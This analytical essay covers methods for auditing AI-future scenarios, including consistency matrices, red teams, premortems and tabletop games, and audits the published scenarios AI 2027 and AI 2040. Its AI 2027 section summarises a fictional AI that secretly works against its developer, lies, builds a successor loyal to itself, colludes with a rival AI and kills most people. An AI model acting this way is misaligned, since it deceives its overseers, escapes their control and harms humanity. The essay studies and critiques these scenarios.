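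In the Lima project, Kosow gave the match between the two underlying models, a water simulator and a cross-impact matrix, only 2 out of 6. Their results looked compatible, but the analysts had compared the models themselves only selectively. An AI scenario with an economic model attached could have the same problem if the story includes a strict regulator but the model includes no cost or delay from regulation.

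### Why a consistent scenario may still be unlikely

Kosow treats consistency as necessary but not sufficient for plausibility. A consistent world is one that could sustain itself if it came about. How likely it is to come about depends on where society starts and on events outside the matrix.

Analysts sometimes count how many starting combinations end up in each consistent world. The count depends heavily on how the analyst adjusts inconsistent combinations, so it can be misleading to read it as a probability. Weimer-Jehle describes four adjustment rules. The usual one changes every ill-fitting condition at once, and another changes only the one that fits worst. All four rules lead to the same consistent combinations, but they can assign the starting points differently. In the original worked matrix, the usual rule sends seven of the eight starting combinations to the weak world. Changing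 only the worst-fitting condition sends four there and three to the strong world, and the result for the eighth depends on how the analyst breaks a tie.

Real applications have the same difficulty. Schweizer, Jamieson-Lane and colleagues (2023), in *Pathways for socio-economic system transitions expressed as a Markov chain*, studied a model of population, income and education with 27 possible combinations. One consistent combination is a poverty trap, with high population, low income and low education. Under the usual rule, the only starting point that led to the trap was the trap itself. When they adjusted the conditions one at a time in a fixed order, six starting points led there. A forecaster who read these counts as probabilities would give the trap about a 4 percent chance under the first rule and about 22 percent under the second, though the choice of rule has no bearing on how common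 such traps are.

### The scores are opinions

Experts give a 2 to an influence they consider stronger than a 1, but they don't measure it as twice as strong. The method adds the scores as if they had. Ross, Gershenzon and Kleefeld (2026), in *Beyond Consistent Scenarios*, point this out and conclude that consistent scenarios reflect one panel's collective judgement rather than measured equilibria. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't affect which combinations pass, but stretching only some parts of the scale can.

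An auditor can easily check whether this matters in a particular case. In the original worked matrix, all eight results follow from the plus and minus signs alone. In every combination that fails, at least one chosen state has nothing in its favour and something against it. After the change to +2, the weak world fails only because the alarm from a race outweighs the effect of lax enforcement. If the experts can't defend that comparison, the auditor should report the result as undecided.

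The choice of experts matters too. *Analysis of the energy consumption of private households in Germany* took its scores from three economists, four engineers and three experts with a background in political science. All ten worked at the same institute, which made it easier to hold several long rounds of questions but may have left shared assumptions unchallenged. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) combines the method with panels of AI-simulated experts. These should be much cheaper to consult, but experts simulated by one language model may have even more in common than colleagues do.

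Experts can also leave out a condition. The worked matrix doesn't include courts or foreign rivals, so it contains the hidden assumption that neither would change the result. If a foreign company kept racing, domestic developers might not hold back even under strict enforcement.

Simple addition can also misrepresent conditions that work only together. An inspector needs both the legal right to enter a data centre and the skill to understand what is running there. Either alone achieves almost nothing, but a simple matrix would add points for each towards a successful inspection. Weimer-Jehle proves that the method can represent any system with a finite number of states, including this one. However, complicated cases may need extra conditions that exist only to make the sums work, and these make the matrix harder for outsiders to follow.

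### Societies between stable states

Most transformative AI scenarios describe a transition, and societies in transition pass through combinations of conditions that can't last. Kosow reports the criticism that consistency is the wrong standard for complex, changing systems, because inconsistencies indicate where change will come from. Schweizer and colleagues similarly treat consistent combinations as stable and inconsistent ones as likely to change. An inconsistency partway through a scenario may therefore be what causes the change it describes, but the same inconsistency is a defect in a final state presented as lasting.

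The order of events can decide where a transition ends. Suppose, using the original scores, that a strong government has strict enforcement and developers are racing. If the developers react first, they hold back, and the strong world follows. If the race drains the government of engineers before the developers react, the weakened government can't keep enforcement strict, and the weak world follows. Both outcomes fit the same matrix and starting point, so an author who describes either one has assumed who moves faster and should state that assumption.

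Some systems never settle into a stable state. Suppose a race between developers alarms the government into building capacity (+2), while restraint by developers makes it complacent, so it cuts the regulator's budget (−2). None of the eight combinations is then consistent. If the system starts in the strong world, the government loses capacity, enforcement becomes lax and developers begin to race. The government then takes alarm and rebuilds capacity, enforcement becomes strict and developers hold back again. An auditor who insisted on a consistent ending would reject even an accurate account of this world.

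During such a cycle, a temporary setback can look like failure. Ross and colleagues extend the method to estimate how much effort it takes to move from one consistent combination to another, and in what order the conditions respond. They warn that pressure on one condition can eventually reverse its own effect through the rest of the network, and that someone who monitors only the direct influences may mistake the reversal for a failing transition. A signpost such as "enforcement has weakened for three months" therefore needs an account of what normally happens next.

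A consistent ending must also be reachable. In *Polyscene*, a combination counts as an outcome only if a plan can reach it within a budget and every state along the way satisfies the consistency constraints. The first requirement suits an audit well, since a scenario that ends in a lasting treaty is of little use if nothing in it could lead to the treaty. The second may be too strict if the constraints exclude every unstable period.

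Irreversible events cause the most trouble. Schweizer and colleagues caution against tracing changes between combinations when one condition can't be undone, such as a technological breakthrough. Nobody can undo the creation of a superintelligence the way a government can rebuild a neglected regulator. In the six-sentence story, the company needs twelve months of uninterrupted work to finish the successor. If enforcement stops an unstable race after eight months, the company still has four months of work left. If the race lasts fourteen months, the company finishes, and the return to a consistent world comes two months too late. The scores contain no durations, so the auditor has to estimate them separately from hiring rates, court timetables and model training times.

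## Testing a scenario with a red team

Auditors can only score or negate conditions that occur to them. The analyst left courts and foreign rivals out of the worked matrix, and no arithmetic on its scores would have revealed the gap, but a judge reading the scenario might have noticed it immediately. A red team is a group of people assigned to find flaws in a scenario. They play its actors and try moves the author didn't expect, or they challenge its steps one at a time.

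A red-team member playing a regulator does what a regulator in that position would do, to see whether the scenario's plot still holds up. This is a narrower job than a peer reviewer's, which is to judge whether a piece of work is sound. Unlike a devil's advocate, who argues against a group's preferred view on request, whatever they privately think, a red-team member may sincerely believe the story is wrong. AI companies also use "red-teaming" for security testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A scenario's red team instead looks for steps in the story that its author can't defend.

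### Asking what happens next

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025) challenges people with a policy proposal to write a plausible scenario in which the proposal makes the world better. The AI Futures Project thinks many proposals would fail this test. Someone who calls for democratic, multinational development of AGI may find that they have no plan beyond approving of democracy. Someone who recommends retraining, because it helped after earlier waves of automation, may notice that AGI could also do the jobs people retrain for. The slogan "Beat China" leaves out what the United States would do with a one-year lead.

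A proposal can also miss the main problem. Liability law might prevent some risky products, but it offers little help to a company that distrusts its own best system and has a Chinese rival two months behind. The AI Futures Project accepts that someone more worried about criminal misuse would write a different scenario, in which liability might matter more.

Its most useful question for institutions is "Is the world in equilibrium?" The world is in equilibrium if every actor has already done what best serves its interests, given what the others do and the limits it faces. In a story about a treaty, an auditor would ask why each country isn't looking for a way out. The payoff tables for the US and China cover the same question for two players, and here it applies to every character.

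The AI Futures Project found a fault in its own draft of *AI 2040* this way. It wanted the US and China to agree to pause development before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. It then realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify compliance, much of which didn't exist. It added a crash programme, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", earlier in the story and changed which policies it considered most urgent. The new version fixes the order of events but also assumes that someone will fund the programme before there is a deal and that the programme will succeed in time.

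A commenter on the post objected that the equilibrium question is useless for leaders like Donald Trump, whose tariffs and export controls the commenter attributed to ego or whim. According to a footnote in the post, actors don't always serve their own interests, for example because they are ignorant or fail to coordinate, but authors should make the reasons explicit. This partly answers the objection because readers can then judge the reasons, though it doesn't make an impulsive leader easier to predict. If a plot depends on a leader's whim, the author should also check how it would end if the leader had a different one.

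The AI Futures Project admits that scenarios have several drawbacks. A scenario doesn't show which details its author is confident about or which ones matter, so readers may argue over trivia. It also takes longer to read than a list of principles. Authors can become more confident while still being confused about parts they glossed over, and they can become too attached to one story, partly because detail makes it seem more likely. Outside critics can help clear up the confusion. To avoid relying on one story, the project recommends policies that would also work in many other plausible futures.

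### Starting from failure

The psychologist Gary Klein described how to run a premortem in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), an article for managers. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly, and everyone privately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including ones they would normally be too polite to mention. They then take turns reading out one reason each until they have recorded them all. For the six-sentence story, the leader could announce that it is 2031 and the first superintelligence has disobeyed its operators.

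In a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 percent more reasons for it, but the researchers didn't assess the quality of those reasons. The common claim that premortems make people 30 percent better at identifying the causes of failure comes from this experiment. Klein cited it as showing a 30 percent gain in the ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes", which Collins, in *The premortem*, points out is a misstatement of the result. If a premortem lengthens an auditor's list from 20 assumptions to 26, the extra six may all be trivial.

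In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010), 178 students each used one of five methods to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. According to Collins, the premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. Confidence recovered most in the premortem group after the students proposed solutions. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident, and a change in confidence doesn't show that the students found real flaws.

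A 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins also describes, is closer to an audit because the researchers knew what had gone wrong in a real project. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Some teams held premortems and others brainstormed. The premortem teams identified more risks that an expert panel rated as both creative and plausible, and they were better at finding the surprises that had occurred in the real project. This is decent evidence that premortems help with engineering plans, but nobody has run the same test on scenarios about governments.

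Premortems can also bias people. In the studies that Gandhi (2021) summarises in *Problems with Premortems*, premortems reduced overconfidence, but people blamed the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck, more than on their own skill or effort. An author doing a premortem alone might therefore blame a foreign rival before questioning the policy they recommend.

Miller and Rosenblum (2017) have used premortems in government and warn that the results, or even the fact that one took place, may leak to the press or Congress. They therefore held theirs in a trusted group, without a written record. Officials on a red team may need similar protection, such as an agreement that the auditor will publish their objections without their names.

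### Assigned and sincere dissent

A red team assigns people to disagree, which may be a weakness. In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two experiments on assigned dissent. In the first, groups of four discussed by computer how much to compensate an injured person. Every participant favoured a low sum. The messages they received were scripted, and in some groups one member argued for a high sum. Participants learned either that she believed this or that the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate.

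Although the arguments were identical, people who faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who faced a devil's advocate thought of more reasons to support the view they already held.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether a devil's advocate would do better if everyone knew she believed what she was arguing, and found that it made no difference. Only sincere dissent led participants to propose more solutions, and more creative ones, to a management problem.

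Other researchers found something similar in an experiment with 201 employees and managers, reported in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002). In groups of three, real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop members from looking only for information that supported their preferred choice.

Assigned critics may still be better than none. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review that found people made better judgements when they heard a devil's advocate than when they didn't. In Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey's *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), groups became less likely to persist with a losing choice when their members really disagreed and one of them also played devil's advocate.

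In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also offers a counterproposal, in 25 groups working on a complex plan. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer. An auditor who only wants to find weak assumptions may therefore not need to ask the red team for a rival scenario.

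Nemeth doubts that red-teaming can reproduce the benefits of sincere dissent. Business Standard's *Book Extract*, from a book on group decisions, suggests giving roles to experts with different knowledge or perspectives instead of appointing artificial dissenters. For example, a retired judge who thinks a court would suspend the ban doesn't have to pretend to disagree with the author.

### Playing the story out

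In a tabletop exercise, players take the roles of governments, companies or officials and decide what to do as a crisis develops, while a facilitator runs the session. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour exercise at RAND. In each, 10 to 16 players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council during a massive cyberattack. They learned only in the second turn that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible.

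Before that, they favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. They also wanted a detailed response plan, which they thought the US government didn't have. If the president in a scenario responds sensibly to such an attack within a day, the author has assumed that someone quickly identified the attacker and that the government had a plan.

The largest body of experience with AI games comes from Intelligence Rising, in which teams play the US, China and technology companies developing advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. Teams choose their actions without knowing what the others will do that turn. The facilitator then works out the results, sometimes with dice.

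Government teams usually reacted to problems late. Companies told governments that safety was important but often neglected it themselves. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, at least one team usually broke the agreement. No team delayed deploying such AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

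Some of these results were partly built into the game. Its designers made companies race ahead unless governments acted early, because they thought regulators usually have to catch up with new technology. The tabletop version allowed each team two policy actions per two-year turn. That is a severe assumption about how much a government can do, so the games provide little independent evidence that real governments would be slow. The broken agreements are more informative because players chose to break them, although cheating in a game has far milder consequences than cheating on a treaty.

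The evidence also comes from the memories of three facilitators, all of whom helped design the game. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players already knew a lot about AI, and most games with a known location took place in Britain. In the games, the Chinese government often seemed more consistent about safety than the American one, but the players came mainly from the US and Europe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and add that even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

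The choice of roles also limits what an exercise can reveal. The AI Futures Project says its tabletop exercise produces scenarios roughly in equilibrium, because each player follows the incentives of their role. But *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, advertises a version in which the US government is a single role, so no player is assigned to be a senator who refuses to approve the president's treaty. The exercise in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* gave separate roles to bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, and its players had to deal with conflicting priorities and institutional blind spots.

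### Raising capability until the rules fail

A red team can also test an institution's written rules without any players. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (Poudyal, 2026) tested 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia against 15 scenarios, which covered five kinds of activity at three levels of AI capability. At the lowest level, AI assists a person who stays in control. At the next, it carries out a limited task while a person sets the goals and reviews the results. At the highest, it acts with standing authority and little review.

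One series starts with an assistant that remembers a student's work in a single course. The assistant then keeps a profile across courses, and finally becomes an agent that acts across the university's systems. All five universities had a usable way to handle the single-course assistant, but none had one for the other two versions. Poudyal calls the first level at which the rules fail a breakpoint.

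To pass, a university's documents had to identify who decides, on what criteria and by what procedure, and provide suitable safeguards and review. Documents that did not identify a decision-maker failed, even if their principles were strong. Five universities and five activities gave 25 cases at each of three levels. The documents provided a complete path to a decision in 16 cases at the lowest level, four at the middle level and none at the highest. In 50 of the 75 cases, they named someone responsible but gave that person too little guidance on how to decide.

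Some decline was likely, since Poudyal designed each level to be harder than the one before. Where the breakpoint fell and why are more informative than the decline itself. Poudyal scored the cases alone and used only public documents. A university could have internal rules that would handle some of the cases, and staff might improvise well when the documents are unclear.

An auditor can use the same method on a law in a scenario. Suppose a law requires a company to report a dangerous incident within three days of its managers learning of it. The rule still works if AI drafts the report, or if AI investigates and a manager reviews its findings. But if an AI system later decides by itself which incidents managers hear about, the three-day period may never start. A scenario in which AI takes over a company's internal work should therefore specify who updates the reporting law, and when.

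### A red team of institutions

A red team of six people with different jobs can find many hidden assumptions about institutions in an AI scenario. The table gives each member's main question and what it reveals in the six-sentence story.

| Member | Question | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Budget official | Who pays for this, and from what date? | Nobody has set aside money to monitor a 21-month ban |
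| Judge | What evidence would justify this order, and can the court see it? | The case for the ban depends on tests of an unreleased model |
| Agency head | Which of my staff will do this, and what will they stop doing? | The engineers who tested the model may also have to police the ban |
| Legislator | Why would I vote for this now, and what could change my mind? | The ban passes within three months, although nobody has been harmed |
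| Firm's lawyer | What can my client still do legally? | The ban covers only "the largest training runs" |
| Foreign ministry official | What does my country gain by agreeing, and what if we wait? | Two countries copy the ban without getting anything in return |

Each member should read the scenario alone and write down objections before hearing anyone else's. They then play their roles within the limits of the negation test. The auditor retells the story after each move and records whether the ending changes. The author can revise the story, state the assumption or explain why the move wouldn't work.

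The answer to the lawyer's question could change the ending. The company has nine months of work left when the ban starts in April 2029. If it can continue with smaller, legal training runs at half its previous speed, the work takes 18 months, and the company finishes the successor at the start of October 2030, three months before the safety research is done. Any speed above about 43 percent of the original would ruin the ending, because the company would finish in less than 21 months. The author may be right that smaller runs wouldn't be enough, but the ending depends on that assumption and the story doesn't mention it.

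The foreign ministry official should know how one of the other two governments works, because a diplomat from the author's own country may know what that country wants from the deal but not what would persuade the others. The budget official should have handled a real budget, since someone playing the part might assume, as the author did, that the money will be available.

A team that shares the author's worldview will miss most of what the author missed. Suppose each of six readers has a 25 percent chance of noticing a hidden assumption. If their chances are independent, there is an 82 percent chance that at least one notices it. If they think so alike that either everyone notices it or nobody does, the chance stays at 25 percent. For example, six readers who all expect politicians to recognise the danger of superintelligence may not question how quickly the scenario's legislature votes.

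Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, found a similar problem in an experiment with 135 groups of three. Each group had to choose the best of four job candidates, but each member had only part of the information needed. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate at the start hardly ever found the right one. Groups whose members disagreed at the start did significantly better, even when no member had started with the right answer. This was mainly because they discussed the candidates more intensively.

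A scenario can't be scored against known answers, so the experiment can't show how much a mixed red team would improve one. But it suggests including someone who thinks the scenario's main premise is wrong, even if the author is confident that this person is mistaken. An economist who expects AI to spread as slowly as electricity did could test a scenario about superintelligence, and an AI researcher who expects superintelligence within two years could test one in which society adapts gradually.

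## Two published scenarios audited: AI 2027 and AI 2040

The AI Futures Project has published two scenarios with enough detail about institutions for a full audit. *AI 2027* (April 2025) is a forecast, and *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) is a recommendation. Four people co-wrote both, so an assumption that appears in both may simply be one the group shares.

### The story of AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, an American company called OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. China steals one of them, Agent-2, in February 2027. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person and secretly works against the company. OpenBrain's safety researchers write a memo about their suspicions, and in October someone leaks it to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, the White House places the company under an Oversight Committee of executives and officials.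 The story splits in two when the committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, and the successor wins the government's trust. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace deal that serves only themselves, and in 2030 the AI they designed together kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. The company catches Agent-4 lying, shuts it down, starts again from a model whose reasoning people can read, and has an obedient superintelligence by April 2028.

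Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them. For the slowdown ending, they then looked for the most likely path from the same point to a future in which humans stay in control. The slowdown ending is therefore a forecast conditional on things going well, and they admit that it makes optimistic technical assumptions.

| Assumption | Stated? | Load-bearing? | Vulnerable? | Signpost |
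|---|---|---|---|---|
| The White House grasps the situation only in August 2027 | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Officials give loss of control as the reason for an order |
| The President doesn't restrain OpenBrain before October 2027 | Yes | For both endings | Yes | An order limits a model that a company uses only internally |
| One American company stays months ahead of the others | Yes | For the slowdown | Yes | Rivals match its best model within weeks |
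| An employee leaks the memo | Yes | For the slowdown | Yes | Companies take leakers to court |
| The Oversight Committee can make OpenBrain obey | No | For the slowdown | Yes | A company ignores a condition in a government contract |
| Courts let the government move rivals' computing power to OpenBrain | No | For the slowdown | Yes | A court suspends an order against an AI company |
| Congress doesn't stop the work in late 2027 | No | For the race | Not very, in so short a time | Leaders of both parties back a bill to halt training |
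| The US refuses China's offers of a pause | Yes | For the race | Yes | The two governments discuss inspections |
| China doesn't go to war when it falls behind | Yes | For both endings | Yes | Chinese forces prepare to blockade Taiwan |

### What the government knows, and what it wants

AI 2027's assumption that the government becomes alarmed late fails the negation test, although it looks crucial. A few dozen officials already know in January what Agent-2 can do. OpenBrain presents it to the National Security Council in February, and by May the President and his advisers agree that AGI is probably imminent. They respond by tightening security. When the pace of research alarms them in August, they strengthen export controls and plan how to give OpenBrain its rivals' data centres. If they had become alarmed in May with the same aims, they would probably have started racing harder three months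 sooner.

The ending depends much more on the government's closeness to OpenBrain. In February the President follows advisers from the technology industry, who tell him that nationalising the company would destroy what makes it valuable. In July OpenBrain's American competitors ask for rules to slow it down, but by then OpenBrain has the President's support. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 is evidence against this assumption, because an administration that had opposed licensing acted against a leading company within three days. It isn't strong evidence, because those models were on public sale, while Agent-4 never leaves OpenBrain's data centres.

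The assumption that one company leads is already in doubt. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. In its alternative scenario, two American rivals are only one month behind OpenBrain, so a committee that supervised OpenBrain alone could not slow the field for more than a month.

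### Two votes

In both endings of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4, but in opposite directions. If the same ten people sit on the committee, only two of them need to vote differently to change the outcome. If only one had changed sides, the vote would have been 5–5, and the scenario has no rule for a tie.

If each of the ten independently has a 50 percent chance of voting to slow down, the chance of at least six such votes is 38 percent. It rises to 63 percent if each member's chance is 60 percent, and falls to 17 percent if it is 40 percent. Real members would influence one another, so these figures only illustrate how much a small change in opinion could matter. Who picks the members therefore matters too, but the scenario specifies only that several government employees join the company's leaders.

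The committee must also be able to enforce its vote. Its authority comes from an expanded contract between the government and OpenBrain, and AI 2027 doesn't explain what would happen if the executives ignored it. Agent-4 is a bigger obstacle, because it runs the company's cybersecurity and much of its daily business. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain cuts the link through which half a million copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts, and the copies mostly go back to their assigned tasks. The committee can therefore enforce its decision only because Agent-4, the system it is investigating, doesn't resist when the link is cut.

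AI 2027 doesn't explain how the memo leaks despite tight security. In May, OpenBrain sidelines or fires people who sympathise with AI safety, for fear that they might become whistleblowers. In August, the government wiretaps the remaining employees, which exposes the last Chinese spy. Two months later, someone still gets the memo to a newspaper. That is possible, since a person can leak a document once and accept the consequences. Without the leak there is no outcry and probably no committee, and the company's leaders had already been reluctant to pause on circumstantial evidence when China was two months behind.

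The slowdown ending needs several more institutions to cooperate. In November 2027 the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry for national defence, to shut down the AI projects of the next five American companies. Most of their computing power goes to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's total rises from 20 to 50 percent, against about 10 percent for DeepCent, its Chinese rival. The chief executives agree to this in return for concessions, but their shareholders and customers might not. If a court suspended the transfer, OpenBrain would have twice DeepCent's computing power instead of five times as much. OpenBrain has just spent a month training a weaker model for the sake of safety, so it might well lose its lead to DeepCent, whose AI is not under control.

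The committee's later conduct matters if the conclusion is that people still govern themselves, because that requires the committee to give up its power. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the committee could plausibly either give up that power or keep it. If the conclusion is only that humans survive, that conclusion holds however selfishly the committee acts.

The race ending requires very few institutions to succeed. Congress issues subpoenas in October, and many legislators want to stop AI, but no law follows. According to the scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have any real chance of keeping control. Legislatures rarely pass a major law in two months, so the hidden assumption that Congress won't act in time is quite safe as long as the scenario's dates are right.

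### The race with China

In both endings, China wants to stop but the United States doesn't. Chinese diplomats try to discuss arms control in August 2027, without success. In the race ending, the Chinese leader offers what Kokotajlo and colleagues call "unprecedented concessions" in November. Most of the American public favours talks, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop while he is winning, and he agrees with them.

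AI 2027 explains its race well. The side that is ahead expects to win, and the side that is behind fears for its survival. The scenario also makes the race ending depend on one man's answer to one question. Even if the President had accepted talks in November, that alone might not have changed the ending, because Agent-5, the successor built by Agent-4, was already at work inside OpenBrain. An agreement in August would have come before Agent-4 existed.

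In both endings of AI 2027, the American and Chinese AIs jointly design a new AI to enforce a peace treaty, and both countries switch their chips over to it. Neither country's AI cares about people in the race ending, but the American one does in the slowdown ending, where it bargains on its country's behalf. The two governments contribute very little to either treaty, so the scenario provides hardly any evidence about whether human institutions could make one.

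### Why nobody can defend themselves

Vitalik Buterin objects that in *AI 2027* the leading AI gains enormous destructive power while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly improves. The race ending is open to this criticism because there are cures for most diseases by 2029, yet a dozen engineered pathogens spread unnoticed through the world's cities in 2030.

In AI 2027, a single AI controls the advanced chips in both the United States and China by 2030 and has captured governments and the media, so the people who should detect the pathogens depend on the AI that released them. This explains why detection fails in 2030, but other companies still have capable systems in 2027 and 2028. In July 2027, OpenBrain's American rivals release models nearly as good as the one OpenBrain had in January. Hospitals and public health agencies could presumably use those models to prepare, and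 the scenario doesn't explain why they don't.

An auditor should therefore add to the race ending's list the assumption that nobody outside OpenBrain and DeepCent builds useful defences in about two years. This assumption is vulnerable. A good signpost would be the installation of a cheap system for detecting new pathogens in several large cities. Such a system might not save anyone from an AI as capable as the one in the story, but the AI would at least need a different takeover plan.

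### What the authors' grading covers

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the first months of the scenario with what happened. They concluded in February 2026 that measurable progress had run at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. In July they raised the preliminary figure to about 75 percent. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted. They had expected a score of 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, but the best model scored 74.5 percent.

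The quantities they discuss are benchmark scores, revenue, company valuations, computing power and how much AI speeds up research. None of them concerns a government, a court or a regulator. The scenario's chapters on 2025 contain very little of that kind to grade, because the government only receives OpenBrain's assurance that its model is safe. The 65 percent is therefore evidence about how fast the technology moved, not about how accurately the scenario predicted politics.

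*AI 2027* makes its first institutional predictions in its chapters on 2026. By the middle of that year, China's leader has begun to nationalise AI research and to gather the country's best researchers around DeepCent. Late in the year, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. Both predictions can be graded now. One critic, in a post on *AI 2040* discussed below, thinks *AI 2027* did badly in predicting that China's leaders would come to share its view of AI.

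The slower pace also affects the institutional assumptions. At 65 percent of the predicted speed, the stretch from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which fills 2027 in the story, would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. By the same arithmetic, 75 percent gives roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. Both periods include the 2028 American presidential election, whereas the decisive vote in the story takes place more than a year before it. The race ending also depends on Congress staying passive. That assumption looked safe when it had to hold for only two months, but at the slower pace it would have to hold for longer.

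### The deal in AI 2040

*AI 2040* starts from a world in which superintelligence would arrive in 2030. Congress passes a modest transparency law in 2027, and AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. In 2029 the United States and China agree not to race. Other countries join them in a group called the Consortium, and the first superintelligence appears in 2040. Thomas Larsen, the lead author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim is to spread development over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one.

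Daniel Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that in AI 2040, AI keeps improving throughout the 2030s, with some pauses at key points rather than one ten-year pause. By 2035 AI matches the best professionals in nearly every field, and governments are trying to keep the economy from more than doubling each year.

The central rule is total research transparency. New chips go to two kinds of registered data centre. In one, AI systems answer customers' questions, and the connections between chips are too slow for efficient training. In the other, companies do research and train new models, and everything they do there is public. Inspectors from several countries work on site. Each government regulates its own companies, but anyone can see whether a company is breaking a rule. Publication also helps weaker companies catch up, which the AI Futures Project intends because it wants to avoid a monopoly.

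Verification depends on finding the chips. According to Rodriguez and Cox, about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare, and monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new centre. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, partly from manufacturers' customer records.

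The missing chips could matter a good deal over eleven years. Kokotajlo guesses that research goes about three times slower with ten times less computing power, so a secret project with 1.5 percent of the world's chips would work at about a seventh of the speed of a project that had them all. If the faster project needed one year to get from automated research to superintelligence, the secret one would need about seven and a half. Starting in 2029, it would finish around 2036. This estimate overstates the danger because no single government is likely to hold all the missing chips, but it also understates it because the secret project could read everyone else's published research. Rodriguez and Cox report that a covert project couldn't keep pace with the open ones, but that is less reassuring while the open ones have agreed to stop advancing.

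The deal's last component is mutually assured compute destruction. Both governments can use built-in switches to destroy the new data centres. As a cruder safeguard, each country would build its centres where the other could easily seize them, the United States in Mongolia and China in Canada.

The reason is an objection that Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought calls "dry tinder". While the deal holds, the world's stock of chips might grow a hundredfold. If the deal then collapsed, the race would restart with far more computing power. By Kokotajlo's rule, research would go about nine times faster, and a step that once took twelve months would take less than six weeks. Destroying all the new centres would restore the twelve months. But if one new chip in ten survived, the step would take about four months, and if one in a hundred survived, about nine. The switches also can't delete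 published research, so the second race would probably be faster than the first even if no new chips survived.

### How likely the authors think it is

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that individual authors give Plan A a 3 to 15 percent chance, while some accounts say 5 to 20 percent. The lower range fits the July 2026 launch, because Kokotajlo's own estimate was then 15 percent. It had risen to 18 percent by early August, according to his interviewer at Lawfare, and Timewell notes that the project was still revising the site in late September. The wording may matter too, since Rodriguez and Cox refer to the probability of Plan A "or something like it", which is easier to achieve. For the plan as published, 3 to 15 percent is the better range to use, though Kokotajlo's later estimate is above it.

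Friedman also reports the project's estimate that the deal has a roughly 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, or about 6 percent a year if the risk is constant. Together, the two estimates imply a 1.6 to 7.8 percent chance that governments adopt the deal and it lasts ten years without serious impairment. A forecaster therefore shouldn't use the story as a picture of the 2030s, though the plan could still be worth recommending if the alternatives are worse.

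The project's website has supplements called "Plan A Assumptions", "Verification Plan" and "Deal Decline". Few other scenarios have comparable supplements. In the table below, a "yes" in the second column can refer to the story, its supplements or what the authors have said about it.

| Assumption | Stated? | Load-bearing? | Vulnerable? | Signpost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An American president adopts the plan by 2029 | Yes, as the recommendation | Yes | Yes | A candidate in 2028 campaigns for a verified slowdown |
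| China's leaders decide they need a deal | Yes | Yes | Yes | China offers to open a data centre to inspectors |
| Training needs large, visible data centres | Yes | Yes | Less than the others | Someone trains a leading model on small, scattered clusters |
| The monitoring technology is ready in time | Yes | Yes | Yes | A trial detects a deliberate violation |
| Congress, courts and companies let the president carry out the deal | Hardly, according to Friedman | Yes | Yes | Congress passes a law authorising inspections |
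| Chip-making countries and other allies join | Yes | Yes | Yes | Taiwan and the Netherlands ask for something in return |
| Governments can settle disputes without a fixed procedure | Yes | Yes | Yes | A first dispute ends without threats |
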